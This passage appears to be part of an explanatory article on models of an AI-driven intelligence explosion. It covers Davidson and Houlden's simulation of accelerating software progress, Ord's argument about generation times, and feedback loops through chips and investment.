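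The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI takes over. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with thirty AI systems, each as able as the researcher and thinking thirty times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that overall progress would become about five times as fast, which implies ten times for software alone. When the survey asked about separate sources of speed-up, their answers implied 28 times. The formula with λ at 0.6 gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

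The least certain input is the ceiling, the point at which nobody could make software any more efficient. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Efficiency could then improve by a factor of about 10^4, or 10^2 to 10^6 allowing for error, before AI learns as efficiently as a person.

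They then guess how far a learning system could surpass the brain. For example, they allow a factor of 10 to 100,000 because human lives are too short to take in enough data, and a factor of 3 to 300 for better teaching material. Multiplying all the factors gives a gain of up to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 orders because some factors may overlap. Even their lowest estimate, a millionfold gain, is more than a thousand times the 700-fold gain since GPT-2.

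The guess about the ceiling also affects r. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by an equal amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. They started from an r of 1.7, put the ceiling ten tenfold gains away, and expected three of those gains before full automation, which lowers r to 1.2. If the ceiling were only five tenfold gains away, the same three gains would lower r to about 0.7, and progress in the median case would slow from the start.

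During the simulation, r keeps falling, so any acceleration is temporary. The next table applies this rule to three starting values of r, with the other inputs at their medians.

| r at the start | Share of the distance covered before r falls below one | Efficiency gain by then | Peak pace, relative to the pace just after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 70-fold | about 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 47% | 160,000-fold | about 10 |
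| 3.6 | 72% | 90 million-fold | several hundred |

At the median r of 1.2, the feedback loop raises the eightfold initial speed-up by only about 30% before progress starts to slow. At 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models without any adjustment for fixed hardware, the loop multiplies the initial speed-up by ten. The difference between 1.2 and 1.9 is well within the uncertainty of every estimate of r, so the data hardly limit how large the acceleration could be.

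No measurements support the straight-line decline. Burtsev's equation for difficulty produces the same pattern if the help from AI stays constant, but this is also an assumption. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

AI may also hit a lower ceiling than the one in the simulation. Ord lists several possibilities, including the best that neural networks can do and the limits of available training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. AI companies can get around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can practise on problems and check its own answers. That may work for AI research too, but in subjects like biology the feedback is slower and more expensive. The loop could therefore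 produce superb AI researchers while leaving AI much weaker in other fields.

The simulation's main results are the probabilities of compressing several years of AI progress into a short time. A year of progress means what AI achieved in a year at recent rates, from better software and more chips combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that software contributed half of that progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. For comparison, the last column shows the probability if the initial speed-up persisted unchanged and there were no ceiling.

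| Overall progress | Time taken | Probability in the simulation | Probability if the initial pace persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| at least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| at least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| at least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same as they would be with no feedback after the initial jump, because progress speeds up in some draws and slows down in others, and the two roughly cancel. The 57% figure therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which comes from a few surveys and a formula. The value of r matters far more for short bursts, since only an acceleration can fit ten years of progress into four months.

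Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%, though this version also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

### How long each trip round the loop takes

Von Foerster's curve would have failed even if people had kept having large families. As *1960* points out, a population can't do more than double in each generation, even in ideal conditions. On the curve, the population doubles in half of whatever time remains, so with two years to go it doubles in one year.

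Ord makes the same objection to models of AI progress that reach infinity. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time", a term also used for nuclear chain reactions. Most models leave it out because they assume that progress is continuous and that every improvement speeds up research immediately.

Suppose that each AI system takes three months to design its successor, and that A increases by A² each time. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. However fast the improvements grow, A stays finite, because any finite period contains a finite number of steps and each adds a finite amount. In the corresponding continuous equation, A becomes infinite after three months, when the step-by-step version has reached 2.

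Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if A grows without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. For example, if the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the generations together take 30 months. A then becomes infinite even if each generation adds only 1 to it. If the generations instead take three months divided by one, two, three and so on, their lengths still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so A stays finite at every date.

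Growth can therefore be faster than exponential forever without becoming infinite. In continuous models this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as the earlier example where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. If that logarithm doubles every year, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million. Ord suggests this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each became more productive as the logarithm of their number rose. Once each trip takes time, such growth occurs more generally, whenever the proportional gain per trip keeps rising without limit and the generation time does not shrink fast enough for A to become infinite.

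Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to a very short generation time. Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. A company could keep improving the same model after its main training, or use more efficient algorithms to reach a given ability with a shorter run. They find no direct evidence on how far either method can go.

Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Under this assumption, a company has to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, but the probabilities in the simulation changed by no more than about two percentage points. This result depends on training time always being able to fall in proportion as progress speeds up. A three-month run would have to shrink to 11 days if the pace increased eightfold, and to less than a day if it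 increased a hundredfold.

Some loops are already much shorter. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while designing better chip-making machines can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. The loop as a whole therefore probably has a minimum generation time.

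With such a minimum, the growth rate would first climb as AI replaced slow human work, then level off at a high constant value, and finally fall as A approached a ceiling. An analyst who fitted a curve to the first phase would see the kind of pattern von Foerster saw, in which the curve reaches infinity at a particular date.

In Burtsev's model, a small improvement leads to further ones, and the reproduction number is the strength of this effect divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The length of a development cycle limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of the original improvement can grow by at most about 20% every six months, no matter how many researchers a company runs. Delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor in much the same way.

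Progress could be fast even with a minimum generation time. If every generation took three months and was ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up of today's progress could be dangerous.

Ord's argument also implies that no fitted value of r can establish whether an explosion will happen, because r describes only a small part of the curve that determines whether A becomes infinite. A value above one is evidence for an explosion, and a value below one is evidence against it. It would help to know whether r is rising or falling and how much companies can shorten the generation time. Ord proposes that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be much easier to measure than β.

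### Loops outside software

A ceiling, a long generation time and worsening returns would all make an acceleration weaker than a constant r implies. But estimates for a software-only loop can also understate the acceleration, because they leave out any contribution AI makes to improving chips or paying for more of them.

The network model by Davidson and colleagues includes both effects. In this model, acceleration depends on the combined strength of all the loops, which in simple cases is the sum of their individual strengths.

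Suppose that the amount of AI research labour equals the efficiency of the software, multiplied by the performance of each chip and the number of chips. The growth rates of the three factors then add up to the growth rate of AI labour. Now let AI labour grow by 10% a year, and see how much growth it can sustain in each factor:

- **Software.** AI does all the research and r is 0.8, so efficiency grows by 8% a year.
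- **Chip performance.** People still do most of the research, and 10% more AI labour raises total effort by only 0.5%. With an r of 5, close to the estimate for Moore's law, performance grows by 2.5% a year.
- **Number of chips.** AI makes the economy more productive, and companies use some of the additional income to increase their stock of chips by 1% a year.

None of these loops could sustain 10% growth in AI labour by itself. Together they produce 11.5%, so growth keeps accelerating. If r for software were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the total would be 9.5% and growth would slow. Adding loops therefore lowers the r that software needs to keep growth from slowing, but software's r must still meet a minimum.

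The small contribution from chip research has a large effect because the r for chips is so high. This may help explain why Davidson and colleagues found explosive growth in a simulation with only 5% automation outside software. They also report that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this result if automation advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

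The r for software may also be higher when hardware is improving. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from about 4 to 1.7 to account for fixed chips, so a calculation that adds a hardware loop should not apply the full correction.

Software-only estimates based on a single company similarly leave out what companies learn from one another. Burtsev shows that companies whose own loops are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together if they learn enough from one another. Each improvement then speeds up research at several companies, and some of the benefit returns to the company that made it. This effect would weaken if companies became more secretive.

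The main weakness of the wider loops is that they are slow. A company can start using better software almost at once, whereas better chips require new designs, factories and power supplies, which take years. The example with 11.5% growth leaves out these delays, and Ord's argument about generation time applies to any continuous model that reaches infinity. If software can pass the threshold only in combination with hardware, progress can still accelerate, but it cannot get far ahead of the construction of new chips.
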